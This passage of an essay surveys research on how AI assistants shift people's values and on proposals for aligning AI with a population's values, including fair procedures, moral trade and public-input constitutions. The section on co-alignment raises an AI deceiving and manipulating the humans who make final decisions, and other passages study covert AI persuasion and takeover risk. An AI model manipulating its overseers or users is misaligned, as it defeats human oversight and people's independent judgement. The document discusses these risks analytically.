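Writing assistants can influence people who ignore their suggestions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments with 2,582 people.

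In March 2026, Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported that biased suggestions in those experiments moved people almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of the people the AI helped called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people that AI can make mistakes didn't protect them from its influence. The researchers biased these assistants deliberately, but a company could introduce a bias by accident, and its users would be just as unlikely to notice.

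AI can also weaken a prejudice. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose character traits for men and women after reading descriptions by GPT-3.5. Descriptions that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern.

Researchers know less about how long such changes last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) still found an effect two weeks after a chatbot deliberately tried to shift people's moral judgements, but the study had only 53 participants. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested everyday use with 3,160 people. It found that eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034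 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

Weekly surveys in the same study showed no clear sign of the effect building up, which the loop would require. But the chatbot argued about only one policy, and 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned it. A general slant, such as a habit of treating the user's interests as the only ones that matter, could appear in far more conversations.

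### What each proposal would have people do

If AI can change people's values, developers might try to make it help those values improve. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed *progress alignment*, in which an AI learns from history how moral views change and uses this to avoid locking in present views. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models for each of nine centuries to stand in for people of the time.

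The researchers then set AIs three tasks: following the values of each century as they changed, predicting the values of later centuries, and interacting with simulated people whose values the AI's answers could change. In the last task, an AI scored well if the simulated people's values changed as they did in real history, or ahead of it. The table gives each method's best result under either of two training techniques. Higher scores are better, but scores for different tasks aren't comparable.

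| Method | Following | Predicting | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain each century on its current values | 7.03 | 31.68 | 38.65 |
| Extend past trends one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Extend past trends two centuries ahead | 6.75 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Forecasting hardly helped. An AI that only kept up with the present did best even at the prediction task, and the longer forecast did best on the last task by less than 1%. The researchers call these results exploratory and admit that their models reflect historical values only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that every model, including the one for the thirteenth century, started as a modern model already trained on modern text. The texts are also almost entirely in English.

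A deeper problem with the scoring is that it counts later values as progress. That works for the abolition of slavery, but factory farming is also recent, and an AI that learned to extend every trend would extend that one too.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for changing institutions at the same time as AI. In one of its examples, a person's wish for meaningful connection is measured as time spent on an app, then as daily user numbers, then as quarterly revenue. An AI that perfectly obeyed the company would pursue the revenue and could leave the app's users lonelier.

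To prevent this, Edelman and colleagues propose that researchers develop *thick models of value*, which record why people care about something and separate lasting values from cravings and slogans. If a user asked for help with healthy living, an AI using such a model might learn that they wanted to enjoy being active rather than live as long as possible. They also suggest that large groups of consumers could hire an AI agent to bargain with companies and pay them according to how much their products improved people's lives.

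This plan targets companies' incentives, but Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and they list as an open problem how to measure a good life in a way that companies can't game. Describing people's values more richly also doesn't necessarily improve those values. A thick model of a planter in 1800 might have included his sincere love of family and land but left out his slaves.

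*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that humans and superintelligence shape a common set of values, with humans adapting their own values as AI develops. Engineers would try to give AI self-awareness and empathy. Automated tools would look for differences between its values and people's, and humans would make the final decisions.

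Zeng and colleagues thus accept performative target shift as part of the plan. When an AI and its overseers disagree, either side may change its position, so someone has to judge which side should. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that understands other minds well could use that understanding to deceive and manipulate. Leaving the final decision to humans would then offer little protection, because the AI could change the minds of the people deciding.

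### The character of AI advisers

MacAskill's more immediate suggestion is to take great care over AI's character, meaning what it volunteers, when it objects, and how it responds to someone with a moral problem. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared this to choosing the personality of the world's entire workforce, including the advisers of heads of state. He expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI, often without strong views about the outcome. At present, a few people at a few companies decide what AI's character will be.

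If a user asks whether to put an ageing parent in a care home, a wholly obedient AI might work out what the user wants to hear and say it. MacAskill would prefer one that helps the user think about what they value, and perhaps mentions the parent's wishes if the user hasn't. He would give AI broad and uncontroversial aims, such as concern for other people, rather than have it promote a particular moral theory.

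Designing an AI's character is the best example of work that belongs to both technical alignment and population-level value alignment. Engineers have to make the character reliable, and it then affects how millions of people reason. MacAskill also thinks that some characters may be easier to align than others, so the choice of character could affect the risk of AI takeover.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill, objected that an AI with no agenda might be safest. It would have no reason to seek power, and any sign that it was pursuing a goal would be a clear warning. MacAskill called this a great argument but wasn't sure whether it succeeds. He mainly doubts it because models learn from text by people who have goals, so a model given no goal may pick up one that nobody chose. A completely obedient model might also imitate the kind of person who follows any order. He considers the question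 empirical, and developers could test it by training otherwise similar models with different characters.

Wiblin's other worry was that people would dislike an AI that tried to improve them, especially if its makers had a different philosophy. Limiting the AI to uncontroversial aims helps, but is a weak safeguard in a society that agrees on something terrible, such as slavery.

### Can AI follow a moving target?

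It is possible to follow a moving target, as shops do when tastes change and courts do when they reinterpret old laws. Developers can likewise retrain a model as people's views change, if it remains corrigible and they update it often enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues persuasively that no one can finish this work, but repeated adjustment may still be good enough.

An AI that changes people's values is harder to judge, because developers must choose which values to judge it by. If they use the values people held before using it, they penalise it for changing someone's mind with a good argument. If they use the values people hold afterwards, it can score well by making people easier to please. Developers would still face this choice if they asked people more often what they want.

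Developers can at least measure the drift. They could randomly give some users a model with a different slant, or compare users with similar people who rarely use AI. In the invented example above, a comparison with people who had never used the models would have shown the full ten-point change. Such comparisons will get harder as fewer people live without AI, which is a reason to start soon.

### Legitimate change and manipulation

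Measuring a change in people's values doesn't show whether it was a good one. Edelman and colleagues would count a change as legitimate if people reconsidered what matters and would endorse the result after further reflection, unlike drift caused by pressure or manipulation. They also suggest signs of improvement, such as a new value correcting an error in the old one or making clear when honesty should give way to tact.

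People who endorse their new values afterwards may have been manipulated into them, so their endorsement doesn't show that the change was legitimate. But requiring people to approve a change in advance would be too strict. Tomasik's Farmer Joe, for example, could then refuse to hear any argument against slavery.

Hewitt and colleagues propose comparing chatbots with *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens takes a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then takes the survey again. People can accept this as a fair way to change minds without agreeing on which way minds should change. The chatbots tended to move people's average views in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals, while conversations about travel did not.

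This is encouraging, but the chatbots did not reproduce every effect of deliberation. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues also warn developers against training models to match the polls, because an AI could reach the same result by worse means. A poll also depends on whom it includes, like any fair procedure.

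Another useful test is whether a method works equally well for opposite conclusions. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot made people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending on what the researchers had told it to do. A method like that is a poor guide to the truth, even when it leads people to a better view, because good evidence should support one side more than the other. The test is easier to apply to facts than to values, but people can use it without first agreeing on which values are right.

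### Dividing the effort

A funder with a million dollars who wants to support both still has to decide how to divide it, since an even split and a split of 99 to 1 both count as working on the two together. In the simple model used earlier, progress on alignment and progress on values make each other more valuable, but that doesn't settle where the next dollar would achieve more. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* urges people to invest now in more resilient institutions, which doesn't answer that question either.

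The loop is compatible with the other positions. A supporter of a moratorium could treat it as another reason to keep powerful AI away from the public. A supporter of deferral could plan to keep AI corrigible and retrain it as people learn more, but would have to monitor how AI affected people's values in the meantime, because those people would later correct it.

Funders don't always have to choose between the two aims, because some work, such as research on AI character, serves both. Some companies may still neglect this work. MacAskill said that Anthropic and OpenAI had teams working on character but that, the last he had heard, Google DeepMind did not.

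Measuring the drift is another candidate for early funding, because the result would affect how to spend the rest. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies are well placed to run long randomised experiments on their own users. If those experiments found that years of use barely changed people's values, the loop would give funders little reason to move money away from technical alignment. If they found a steady drift that people had not noticed, work on values could not safely wait until technical alignment was solved.

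## The case for fair procedures instead of shared values

Measuring how AI changes people's values doesn't determine who should decide which changes to encourage. Some researchers and philosophers think nobody should decide that. They reject the goal of aligning a population's values, and would rather have people who disagree settle on fair rules for AI and for dealing with each other.

One reason to prefer fair procedures to shared values is that people in the past often agreed on terrible things. In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a petition against slavery. Other Quakers passed it from meeting to meeting and did nothing. The Philadelphia meeting didn't forbid its members to own slaves until 1776. If someone had aligned the colony's values in 1687, they would probably have chosen the majority's values, and the four Quakers might never have written their petition.

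In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse credit much of the progress against discrimination to the groups who suffered from it and protested, went on strike and built movements. Those movements began as minorities that most people thought were wrong. Many movements for worse values began the same way, so this history is a reason to keep dissent possible rather than to welcome every disagreement.

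Aligning a population also requires dangerous power, because whoever does it chooses what other people will believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future, because under the right conditions the dictator would work out what is valuable and pursue it. If those readers are wrong, handing anyone that much power would be a disaster. The worry is much weaker for a newspaper campaign that opponents can answer, and weaker still for work that only helps people reflect.

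### Principles that opponents can accept

Even if philosophers discovered the true moral theory, they would still have to convince everyone else, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts that evidence and reason would be enough. An AI built on the theory would then impose it on people who reject it, which could become domination if the AI were powerful enough. A moral parliament has the same problem, because whoever assigns the seats must persuade people who would have assigned them differently.

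Gabriel would look instead for principles that cover only AI. A Catholic and an atheist can agree, each for their own reasons, that a hospital's AI shouldn't lie to patients, even if they disagree about the soul. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Gabriel considers three ways to find suitable principles.

Developers could start from what people already accept, such as human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. The most widely supported rights mostly forbid things, such as violence against individuals, and leave most of an AI's choices open. Rights to health care or education would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. The agreement among published codes of AI ethics is also too general to give much guidance. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that converged on transparency, fairness,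 avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but whose writers disagreed about what these principles required. Private companies wrote the largest share, and people in Africa and South America had little part in writing them.

Even clear principles leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train AI.

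Another way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably rule out actions that benefit nobody, and might insist on human control and on benefits for the worst off. The veil would have protected the slaves of 1800 only if the planters had accepted that they might turn out to be slaves.

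People could also vote. Suppose three equally large groups rank what an AI should put first when honesty, kindness and obedience conflict.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Honesty | Kindness | Obedience |
| B | Kindness | Obedience | Honesty |
| C | Obedience | Honesty | Kindness |

Suppose two out of three groups prefer honesty to kindness, two prefer kindness to obedience, and two prefer obedience to honesty. If people vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the result. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings violates at least one condition that seems mild. Gabriel accepts that no voting system is perfect but still values voting, partly because people's endorsement gives a rule a legitimacy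 that being sensible does not.

Gabriel thinks a fair process can produce unacceptable outcomes. Some oppressive practices have wide support within a society, so developers may need to build in limits that most of its members oppose. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, in case nearly everyone is wrong about something. Both points seem right, but acting on either requires someone to judge the result by a standard other than the procedure.

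Gabriel doubts the assumption, held by some engineers, that they can solve alignment first and load whatever values people choose afterwards. His reason is that reinforcement learning trains an AI to maximise a number, which suits utilitarianism better than theories of individual rights. If people wait to choose principles until the engineers finish, they might find that the available methods favour some principles over others.

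### Living with permanent disagreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, go further than Gabriel and treat disagreement as permanent. They think much work on alignment assumes that rational people would agree if they had enough time and information and no bias. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, which looks for wishes that people would share after idealised reflection. They drop this assumption, comparing it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry.

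On this view, societies hold together because of traffic laws, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Someone who loses a lawsuit may think the judge was wrong and still obey the ruling because they respect the court, fear the police, benefit from the system or are used to it.

They draw four principles for AI from this. A system should adapt to its context, since a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from technical support. Communities should be able to adjust the norms of the AI they use, within limits that the wider society sets. The AI should keep learning as norms change. Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over it.

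This is sensible for chatbots but much harder to apply to superintelligence. Leibo and colleagues think the main danger is any person, AI or coalition gaining overwhelming power, and they would put more effort into institutions that prevent this than into perfecting one system's goals. They want feedback mechanisms that become stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but they give no design for them. If a misaligned superintelligence could defeat every institution at once, spreading authority among them would not help. Their approach therefore still depends on technical alignment, or on no single system getting that far ahead.

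Stable compromises can also be cruel. The United States Constitution of 1787 held together states that disagreed deeply about slavery, partly by counting three fifths of the slaves when it allotted seats in Congress. The slaves had no part in the bargain. Leibo and colleagues mention federal enforcement of school desegregation in the 1950s as a case where coercion kept a disputed rule in place. But the government had decided which side should give way, which is more than managing a conflict.

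### Why most people may never aim at the good

Unlike Leibo and colleagues, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that there may be a correct view of what makes the future good. But they doubt that most people with power would both come to hold that view and act on it, even under fairly good conditions.

People already agree widely about health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people can want them without sharing the same values. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied desires both want to cure malaria. If each had the resources of a galaxy, the first might create minds in unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, and the second might find those lives nearly worthless. Forethought's essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after 100 miles.

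Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes, but politicians already pick advisers who share their outlook, and people may do the same with AI. Greater wealth might make people more generous once they have everything they want for themselves, but billionaires' giving so far doesn't suggest that this happens automatically. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. This is weak evidence about people a million times richer.

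The most fundamental argument is that people may not come to share values whether or not there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, the correct view may seem alien to most people, and they may refuse to act on it or prefer not to learn it. If there are no such truths, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to converge on the same values. Even two utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of mind produces them most efficiently.

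Both halves of the dilemma rely on the claim that only a narrow range of futures would be excellent. If a wide range would be, as the easy eutopia view holds, far less agreement is needed than the dilemma implies.

### How two groups can both gain

People who never agree on values can still trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord defines a moral trade as an exchange after which both parties think the world is better or their moral obligations are better met. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering in exchange, and each thinks the world has improved.

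The gains could be much larger for groups deciding what to do with whole planets. Suppose the Conservers want to keep nature wild, and the Builders want to create happy digital minds. Each group owns half of a living planet and half of a barren one. The Conservers give the living planet 90 of their 100 points and the barren planet 10. The Builders give the barren planet 80, because it gets more sunlight, and the living planet 20. Each group scores points for the land it uses in its own way. The numbers are invented, and the two groups' points can't be compared.

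| What happens | Conservers | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| Each group keeps half of both planets | 50 | 50 |
| They swap, so that each owns one whole planet | 90 | 80 |
| The Conservers give in to a threat | 45 | 90 |
| The Builders carry out the threat | −10 | 40 |
| A majority bans building on either planet | 100 | 0 |

The swap brings both groups close to their ideal without changing anyone's mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar bargain on a larger scale, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and utilitarians get the other galaxies within reach. They also expect superintelligence to make trade easier by finding good bargains and enforcing contracts. MacAskill once thought that if humanity survived, the future would achieve less than 1% of its possible value on average. Arguments like these raised his estimate to about 10%, and further analysis lowered it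 to between 5% and 10%.

Trade works best when people want different things. If the Builders had also given the living planet 90 points and the barren one 10, no swap could have left both groups better off. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two believers who care most about worship but serve different gods. Each could gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other believer. MacAskill and Moorhouse are most doubtful that trade will help when values always call for more resources, since two groups that want every galaxy have little to offer each other.

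### Threats and blocked trades

In the third row, the Builders threaten to breed animals in misery on their half of the living planet unless the Conservers hand over their half of the barren one. The Conservers count that misery as −60. If they give in, they get 45 points and the Builders get 90, which is more than the Builders would have got from an honest swap. If the Conservers refuse and the Builders carry out the threat, both groups are worse off than if they had never met.

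MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even rare threats could destroy much of the value of a future built on trade. Many people think extreme suffering outweighs a similar amount of happiness, and suffering might also take fewer resources to produce. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they may lose resources to those who are more willing. The obvious remedy is a law against such threats, but they aren't sure that every group would accept one or that it would last. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they haven't studied the problem deeply. Researchers publish little about it, partly because explaining how threats work could encourage people to make them.

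The last row shows a blocked trade. A majority that sees little value in digital minds could ban them everywhere, although leaving the barren planet alone is worth only 10 points to the Conservers. Majority rule counts how many people object to something but not how much they care. Trade can also fail if a few people hold all the power, because there may then be nobody to bargain for the best values.

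The timing of a bargain matters too. People who still need houses and medicine might gladly trade away their claim to a distant galaxy to get them. Once they are rich enough to have everything they want on Earth, they may start wanting galaxies. This is a reason to negotiate some things early, although bargains also reflect who happens to be strong at the time.

### A waystation instead of a destination

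With viatopia, MacAskill tries to describe a society in which these bargains and arguments would go well. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares a society aiming for viatopia to a teenager who doesn't know what they want to do in life but can tell that a good education will help.

MacAskill lists conditions that would help a society whatever its goals: material abundance, scientific and technological ability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition and to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. To choose well, the society would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, make decisions in ways that give people as much as possible of what they value, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional. The long reflection is one version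 of viatopia, but a society could keep its options open without setting aside a separate period for thinking.

A utopia is a fixed picture of the best society, and later generations have usually found such pictures appalling. A government could instead ignore the long term and fix the most urgent problem, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks this fails when many huge problems arise at once. A government that had to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom would need some idea of the future it wanted.

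Viatopia provides one, but it doesn't rank its conditions. Faster science can raise the risk of catastrophe, and rules that are hard to overturn leave fewer futures possible. People who accept all the conditions could still disagree about whether to slow AI down.

### Asking the public for rules

Several teams have tried to find out what rules people would give an AI. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution, a list of principles that developers train a model to follow. They used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The model trained on the public's principles did ordinary tasks as well as the comparison model and showed less bias on nine social dimensions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the process is a kind of majority rule.

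*Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's judgements with the Model Spec, OpenAI's existing published rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several contested prompts, and a model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

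That 80% is weaker evidence that people liked the rules than it looks, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may partly explain why it matched people. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI's staff consulted the participants but decided themselves which changes to adopt, and didn't check the final proposals with them. The staff also said that public input was less likely to change the most fundamental rules.

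In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) looked at the reasons behind the rankings. Participants had rated and written criteria for a good answer, about 15,000 of which were usable. The criteria often conflicted. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another called for relevant Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter set with up to four compatible criteria per prompt.

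They tested both versions on 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, who ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Scores based on the criteria predicted which answer an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of comparisons. An AI built to please the crowd would often displease its members. The short version did about as well as the long one, but its criteria were compatible because the researchers had left out those that conflicted. Hitzig and colleagues say that some of the views were irreconcilable and that there is no single correct way to combine them.

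### Accepting a result without agreeing on values

Two other projects tried to bring people closer together. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) introduced the *moral graph*. With a chatbot's help, people describe what they think matters in a particular situation, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion. Other people then judge whether one description is wiser than another for that situation. The graph links the descriptions by these judgements, showing which values people tend to regard as an improvement on others. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

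The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, mediates between members of small groups. Members write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several joint statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a simulated election to choose one. The members criticise the winning statement, and the model revises it. Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

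These results are encouraging for fair procedures. People will accept a process even when they lose, and a patient mediator can find wording that both sides support. But nobody in the trials had to close a business, pay a tax or give up a right because of the result. A planter who calmly lost a discussion about slavery might have behaved very differently if the result had freed his slaves.

The public-input projects also mainly asked how a chatbot should talk. Two people who disagree about abortion may both want a chatbot that sets out each side's arguments, since each fears one that argues for the other side. That agreement is useful, but it doesn't settle whether an AI that runs a health service should fund abortions. As AI moves from advising to acting, people will be less able to avoid their disagreements by asking it to be neutral.

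### Those who have no vote

Every procedure contains some values. Giving each adult one vote assumes that adults count equally, and trade gives more influence to people who own more. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish procedures that give people what they want from procedures that combine their best guesses about what is right. The result of a referendum on factory farming could depend on whether voters asked themselves what they wanted to eat or whether the farms were cruel.

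Leibo and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral principles always import assumptions from a particular moral tradition. This applies to their own principles too. If planters in 1800 had had AI, they would, as a community, have adjusted it to suit plantation life. The limits set by the wider society would have helped only if that society had opposed slavery.

The two-planet bargain has a similar gap, since the table leaves out the wild animals on the living planet and the digital minds on the barren one. If most of the animals live short and painful lives, the swap might make things worse even though both groups are pleased with it. Much past progress came from people who could demand better treatment, but the roughly 200 million chickens that humans kill each day can't do this. Developers could design digital minds that never complain, and people who are never born can't object.

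Gabriel recognises the problem and asks whether the interests of animals and future people should count. Voting can't settle this, because someone must first decide who gets to vote. In a 2025 talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel argued that AI should follow principles that come from fair processes, and that its operation must be justified to the people it affects. But it isn't possible to justify AI's operation to animals.

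People who care about those without a vote could pay for their protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if protecting digital minds is cheap, a small minority could buy that protection from everyone else. Similarly, when Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire, it paid slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The payment helped get the law through Parliament, but it also rewarded the people who had done the harm. If campaigners become known for paying to prevent suffering, others may threaten to cause it to get paid.

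Governments could instead appoint guardians for animals, future people and digital minds, as courts do for young children, and let the guardians veto irreversible harm. A guardian wouldn't need a complete theory of the good, but might not know whether a digital mind could suffer. The people who already had votes would also have to agree to the appointments, so someone would first need to persuade them that these beings matter morally.

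## How fast a population's values can be changed, and whether changes last

Anyone hoping to persuade voters that animals or digital minds matter needs to know how long that takes and whether the change lasts. Every view about whether to improve values before aligning AI assumes an answer. A moratorium meant to give values time to improve must last as long as the improvement takes. Moral advocates need the people they persuade to stay persuaded until superintelligent AI arrives, and supporters of deferral expect people to change their minds fairly quickly once they have good advice.

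Researchers who study changing values measure beliefs, attitudes, deeper values and behaviour. A man who learns that pigs are about as clever as dogs has a new belief. If he then turns against factory farms, he has changed his attitude to one practice. If he starts to consider animals' interests in every decision, he has changed a deeper value, which might also affect how he treats digital minds. If he buys less bacon, he has changed his behaviour. Any of these changes can happen without the others. For example, many people dislike factory farms but still buy bacon. Most of the evidence is about attitudes, but most of the arguments about superintelligence are about deeper values.

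### Forty years of survey answers

Researchers have run the World Values Survey repeatedly since 1981. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024) summarises an analysis of its results by the psychologists Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev. They compared how 406,185 people in 76 countries answered 40 questions, and found that the countries' answers had moved further apart on 27 of them.

The gap between countries grew fastest on questions about personal freedom. It more than doubled on whether homosexuality can be justified, and grew by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The share of Australians who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the first survey that asked to 18% in the latest. In Pakistan the share rose from 32% to 49%. So a country can move about 20 points in either direction on a fairly deep value in roughly four decades, or half a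 point a year.

Countries with similar incomes tend to have similar values, but values don't reliably change in one direction as countries grow richer. Many scholars had expected richer countries to adopt Western liberal values. Between 2000 and 2020, wealth per person grew about as much in Hong Kong as in Canada, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada, and the importance people placed on teaching children to work hard fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong. This gives reason to doubt that wealth from AI would improve people's values by itself. The divergence between countries' values has slowed, though. In the 33 countries with data for each decade since 1990, Jackson and Medvedev found no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s.

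### Changed minds or new generations

A country's average values can shift because people change their minds or because young people with different views replace old people who die. Campaigners can try to change minds faster, but they can't do much about how quickly one generation replaces another.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examines how often changes in people's answers last, using data from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, about two years apart. If someone's answer changes between the first and second interviews because their view has lastingly changed, the third answer should match the second. If the change was a passing mood or a slip, the third answer is as likely to match the first as the second.

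One question was whether a woman who becomes pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all those changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have kept the new answer by chance. In fact 147 did, so Kiley and Vaisey count about 18 lasting changes, less than 1% of the sample. That is probably too low, because some of the 129 would also have really changed their minds. Allowing for this gives about 37 people, still under 2%.

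Kiley and Vaisey repeated the exercise for 183 questions about attitudes and habits. About 40% of them showed no sign of lasting change, and none showed lasting change in more than 5% of people. On several questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, the only people who showed lasting change were 30 or younger. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) then analysed the same interviews with a different statistical method. A model in which opinions stay fixed apart from temporary fluctuations explained the answers better in 71% of the 536 data sets, and a model of lasting change explained them better in 16%. Only three questions showed lasting change in every group studied, and all three were about habits: whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home or went to bars.

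These interviews covered only four years, and slow change can accumulate over longer periods. If 1.6% of people changed their minds permanently every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move ten percentage points in about 12 years, though people who change their minds rarely all move in the same direction. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six surveys that followed people for much longer, and allows for continued change in adulthood after life-altering events. But *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 610 questions from five countries, reports that changes within people are common yet account for little of the lasting difference between them.

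### Same-sex marriage, the fast case

Gay rights were the most striking exception in the American interviews, with lasting changes of mind on all six questions about them. Support for legal marijuana also grew quickly in those years, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

Gallup (2026) has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid. The table shows the share who said yes, using the spring survey where there was one.

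| Years | Share in favour, in order |
|---|---|
| 1996, 1999 | 27%, 35% |
| 2004–2008 | 42%, 37%, 42%, 46%, 40% |
| 2009–2013 | 40%, 44%, 53%, 50%, 53% |
| 2014–2018 | 55%, 60%, 61%, 64%, 67% |
| 2019–2023 | 63%, 67%, 70%, 71%, 71% |
| 2024–2026 | 69%, 68%, 65% |

Support rose by 44 points in 26 years, or about 1.7 points a year. Most of the rise must have come from people who changed their minds, because generational replacement was too slow to explain it. Young people coming of age make up roughly 1.5% of American adults each year. Even if they were 40 points more supportive than the people who died, replacement would have added only about 0.6 points a year.

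The figure for any single year in the table is not very reliable, because each survey has a margin of error of about four points and the questions asked beforehand affected the results even more. Support for same-sex marriage was 42% in May 2004, when the question followed others about gay rights, and 32% in July, when it did not. A researcher who compared the two surveys could have wrongly reported a collapse in support.

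In 2021, when a majority of Republicans supported same-sex marriage, Gallup wrote that views could shift quickly enough to create "a new consensus". Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that Republicans' support has fallen from 55% in 2022 to 37%, while Democrats' support is unchanged at 87%. Many of those Republicans had probably changed their attitude without changing a deeper value, and changed it back when their party's leaders did.

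Acceptance of gay people did not automatically extend to transgender people, either. In 2026, 62% of Americans called gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable, but only 38% said the same about changing one's gender, down from 46% in 2021. Similarly, people who come to care about chickens may not automatically come to care about software.

The speed of this change is also hard to repeat. There were gay people in every kind of family, and when they came out, their relatives had a personal reason to reconsider. Gay people could also argue, vote and sue for themselves, which animals can't do. Over much the same period, the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian hardly changed.

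### What a conversation can do

Campaigners often can't wait decades for attitudes to change, and deep canvassing is a way to change them in one visit. A canvasser knocks on a voter's door, asks what they think about an issue, listens without judging, and swaps personal stories that help the voter see the issue from someone else's point of view.

*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested whether a conversation of about ten minutes at a voter's door could lastingly reduce prejudice against transgender people. *Science* had retracted an earlier paper on the method in 2015. Broockman and Kalla signed up 1,825 Miami voters for what looked like an unrelated survey and randomly assigned them to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Of these voters, 501 came to the door. Canvassers asked those in the first group to remember a time when others had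 judged them for being different, and to use that experience to imagine a transgender person's life.

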